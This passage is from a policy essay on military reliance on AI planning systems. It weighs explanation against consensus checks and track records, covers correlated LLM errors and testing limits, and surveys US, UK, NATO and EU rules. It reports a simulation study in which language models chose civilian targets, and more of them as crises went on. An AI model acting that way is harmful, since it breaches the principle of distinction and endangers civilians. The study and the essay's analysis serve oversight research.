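The convoy stayed off the bridge because an officer found the one fact worth checking and a patrol could check it. Some military writers think commanders will soon lack both the time and the understanding to examine a system's reasons this way, and should ask for a proven record instead. If a system had been right about the last thousand bridges, an officer could reasonably skip the explanation for the next one.

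### Plans too good to explain

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, make the strongest version of this case. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command, though they write in a personal capacity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced systems will find better plans than people do, because they can practise against themselves and needn't start from what people have tried.
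2. The most creative plans will be the hardest to understand. Go masters took a famous move by the program AlphaGo for a mistake, and it proved pivotal.
3. Any explanation a commander can follow may have little to do with how the system reached such a plan, so it creates false confidence.
4. In a fast war nobody has time to test the explanation, and a commander who rejects every puzzling plan may lose to one who doesn't.

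Research on post-hoc rationales supports the third step well. The first two steps are predictions, and most of the evidence for them comes from games with fixed rules. A program can play such games millions of times, with a known result each time, but nobody can replay a military campaign that way. The faults reported from the Air Force's trials were also ordinary ones that a one-line explanation would expose, such as proposing an infrared weapon under cloud.

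Hill and Blair propose two automatic checks from artillery in place of explanations. A battery fires only when separately calculated firing data match within a tolerance. Likewise, a plan should reach the commander only when several independently developed systems agree on it. When the systems disagree, a person should look for the cause, as gunners do when a shot misses.

The first check is hard to reconcile with the argument for it. Hill and Blair's historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses Grant left his supply lines and won, although his subordinate William Sherman expected disaster. If one system proposed Grant's plan and two proposed something conventional, the check would stop Grant's plan and refer it to a person who, according to the second step, can't judge it. The article offers no evidence that systems far better than any general would all propose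 a plan like Grant's, though they might.

Plans are also harder to compare than firing data, which consist of a few numbers. Two convoy plans may use the same road at different times, and someone has to decide whether they match.

### Altimeters and surgeons

A more everyday argument is that commanders already rely on instruments and specialists they cannot audit. A pilot trusts an altimeter without being able to build one, and a commander accepts a surgeon's judgment about which casualty to move first. It would be odd to hold a language model to a higher standard just because it is new.

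This is right about the mechanism, since people can rely on a model sensibly without understanding its parameters. But a pilot does know that a pressure altimeter calculates height from air pressure and gives the wrong height if the crew has set the wrong local pressure. That small piece of explanation prevents crashes, and it resembles the officer's knowledge that patrol reports arrive a day late.

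An altimeter also measures one thing, over a range its makers have tested, and fails in a few familiar ways, whereas a language model accepts any question. Its record on recruiting waivers is little evidence of how well it answers questions about bridges, and a supplier may replace the model before anyone has built up a record. Surgeons are a closer comparison because their cases also vary, but a surgeon examines the patient, answers questions about what they saw, and can lose their licence.

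### Three models and one bridge report

Agreement between systems is useful evidence when their errors are independent. If three models each choose the wrong road 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong in one case in a thousand (0.1³). If every error comes from an outdated bridge report that all three used, they are all wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond a single model's answer.

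Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the report is wrong in 5 percent of cases and misleads all three models each time. In the other 95 percent, each model errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, so each still has an overall error rate of 10 percent.

| | All errors independent | Half the errors from a shared report |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the right road | 72.9% | 80.8% |
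| All three choose the wrong road | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| They disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| A unanimous recommendation is right | 99.9% | 94.2% |

The officer needed more than 95 percent before sending trucks over the bridge. A unanimous recommendation easily meets that threshold in the first column but not in the second. Yet the staff would probably feel more confident in the second case, because the models agree more often. Adding more models that read the same report can't reduce the rate of shared error below 5 percent.

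Artillery has the same weakness. Two crews who calculate from the same target coordinates will get matching firing data even if the observer misread the map. Gunners can correct their aim after seeing where the first round lands, but a convoy commander can't use the first truck as a test.

A better consensus check would compare sources as well as answers. If context records show that three recommendations are all based on the engineers' report, the software should count them as one opinion about the bridge. A recommendation from a system that had searched only the patrol log would count as a second opinion.

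### How often models make the same mistake

Even when the input is sound, different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on two public leaderboards and in a task involving résumés. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 percent, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A force could therefore buy from two suppliers and get nearly the same mistakes from both.

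The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which weakens a proposal that depends on better future systems. Part of this correlation may have a harmless cause, since strong models mainly miss the hardest questions and those where the answer key is wrong. In an older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option. If they had chosen at random, about eight would have picked the most popular option. This agreement could reflect a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

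*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a staff can't know which model is best until it has tested them all, but it is still a good reason not to poll whatever models happen to be available.

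Unlike majority voting, Hill and Blair's check passes only answers on which all the systems agree, and that rule looks better on the same data. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the models can't have been unanimously wrong on more than 1.6 percent. Independent errors would produce a far lower rate, but 1.6 percent is still low enough to be useful. A check with three systems would let more errors through than one with 15, but it would send far fewer split decisions to people.

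These were exam questions, which normally contain the facts a model needs, so most of the errors came from the models. In staff work, the reports also contain errors, which every system may share. Consensus is therefore a reasonable way to catch one model's mistake, but it works poorly for errors in the reports, such as an outdated bridge rating.

### What a benchmark can certify

The case also depends on testing a system before anyone relies on it. If a system errs with probability e, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. A system with a 5 percent error rate would get 59 in a row right less than 5 percent of the time, so a run of 59 is fairly good evidence that a system meets the convoy's threshold. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

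A transport staff could manage 59 tests, but the result would apply only to cases like the ones tested. If one convoy in 20 involves an outdated report, 59 ordinary cases will include about three. To test how the system handles outdated reports, the staff would need 59 cases that contain one, and would probably have to construct them.

Military benchmarks face the same problem with higher stakes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 made decisions over many turns, including which targets to strike. All three models chose civilian targets, breaching the law-of-war principle of distinction at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a single-turn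 benchmark would miss how the models tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

The models were public and not adapted for military use, and newer ones have replaced them. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how adapted systems would behave, or to measure decisions against a single right answer. The study's more lasting result is that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A commander can't see that choice in a single recommendation, even a well-explained one.

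Results like these can disqualify a model more easily than certify it. If each model ran 30 simulations, as the total suggests, a model with no civilian strikes in those runs might still make one in nearly one simulation in ten. WARBENCH's finding that explicit reasoning improved legal compliance is similarly limited, since it can help someone choose a setting but not decide whether to trust a plan.

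Rare and new situations are hard to test because there are few or no examples of them. Enemies can also adapt to a model. If they learn that it favours short roads, they can mine those roads, and the model's past success rate no longer applies. Benchmarks also have to define in advance which targets are civilian. In Minab, the database reportedly failed to list a school as civilian, so a model that avoided every target listed as civilian could still have recommended striking it.

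A force that relies on testing has to fund it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two thirds. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if new weapons rules compressed testing. Less testing would weaken the case for trusting results without explanations.

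### Answering for the decision

Suppose the model has been right about 59 bridges and the trucks fall through the sixtieth. When an inquiry asks the commander why they approved the route, "the system is usually right" is a reason, possibly a respectable one, but the commander also needs to explain why they thought this bridge was like the other 59. It wasn't like them if its rating was 38 hours old and the tests all used fresh reports.

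A track record also can't show how much risk the commander was willing to accept. The threshold came from judging a collapse to be 19 times as bad as a needless detour. Nobody can test whether that judgment was correct, so a person has to make it and defend it.

The law of armed conflict treats decisions in a similar way. People who plan an attack must take feasible steps to verify the target, and they are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway, though it convicted him on other charges, because he had honestly believed that Soviet forces were about to attack. He was wrong, but the tribunal could examine why he expected the attack. An inquiry can't examine the reasons of a commander who can say only that three systems agreed.

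Drinkall describes a related worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a decision so thoroughly that it becomes unclear who is responsible. In Hill and Blair's example, Sherman could carry out a plan he thought reckless because he trusted Grant, and Grant answered for it. A commander who carries out a machine's plan without understanding it is in Sherman's position, but without anyone who made the plan and can answer for it as Grant did.

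The duty to give reasons requires that someone can state their own reasons and that investigators can reconstruct what that person knew, but not that anyone has a faithful account of the model's computation.

### American rules

US policy on these points is changing. The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in 2021. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This applies mostly to the system as a whole, so a force could meet it with good manuals and never explain why the model chose a particular route.

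The principles are departmental policy, and their current standing is uncertain. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the January strategy omits them and directs officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. There is no public sign that the department has formally withdrawn them.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has more force because it binds the department's own personnel. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. But the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and a language model that recommends a supply route isn't one. A model that drafts target lists for people to approve may not be one either.

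On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them, and calls for standard testing methods. It doesn't include traceability or explanation among the required qualities, so it is closer to Hill and Blair than to the 2020 principles.

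The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization act would require the systems it covers to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For a language model, the data is easy to store but the logic is not. A supplier might offer the model's reasoning trace as a record of the logic, but the trace can omit whatever decided the answer. The final text should require records of the full context and enough information to run the model again.

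The House version would bring planning tools under the directive by covering systems that recommend or materially influence decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that ordinary planning has built-in checks because many planners with different expertise take part. He said AI may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. The convoy would probably still fall outside the directive, since moving supplies isn't a use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change that would treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. But even lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research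 Service (2026).

Both versions were still drafts in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain.

The department already has a record-keeping rule for another kind of AI output, software code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as unverified input, and developers are fully accountable for it. A similar rule for staff plans would be short and fairly easy to follow.

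### British, NATO and European texts

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is an internal directive, so it binds the ministry's personnel but gives outsiders no rights. It puts into practice principles from 2022. One of these requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the means to do so be built into the design. This goes further than the American principle because it mentions outputs, but the word "appropriately" still leaves each project to decide how much a commander needs to understand.

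NATO's 2021 strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among six principles of responsible use. Allies have committed to these principles politically, but the principles aren't law, and it is up to each country to apply them.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and the most specific about what a person using a system should receive. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it. These duties cover, for example, software that prioritises emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, but probably not a civilian agency's route planner for relief convoys.

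The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect the convoy's drivers either. Its duties for high-risk systems aren't yet in force even for civilian uses. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

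### Which duties a record can meet

Taken together, these texts and the reply from responsibility impose several duties, and a context record can meet only some of them.

| What an inquiry asks | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What information did the model have, and how old was it? | The context record |
| Which model, version and settings produced the advice? | The context record |
| Did anyone look for newer information? | The record for software searches, and a note by the officer for telephone calls |
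| Had anyone tested the system on cases like this? | Test results, with a person's reasons for thinking the case was similar |
| Why was the risk to the drivers acceptable? | The commander's own reasons |
| Why was a target lawful and the expected civilian harm not excessive? | The commander's own reasons, with legal advice |

People also invent reasons after the fact, so the commander should write theirs down before anyone knows the outcome. For the convoy, two sentences are enough:

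> The trucks may go as far as the fork, because losing half an hour there is better than missing the 1200 deadline. Nobody crosses until the patrol confirms at least 30 tonnes, because I won't risk the crews on a 38-hour-old rating.

A language model could write this note in seconds, and a busy commander may be tempted to let it. The inquiry would then have a plausible justification under the commander's name, but would still have to ask what the commander had thought.
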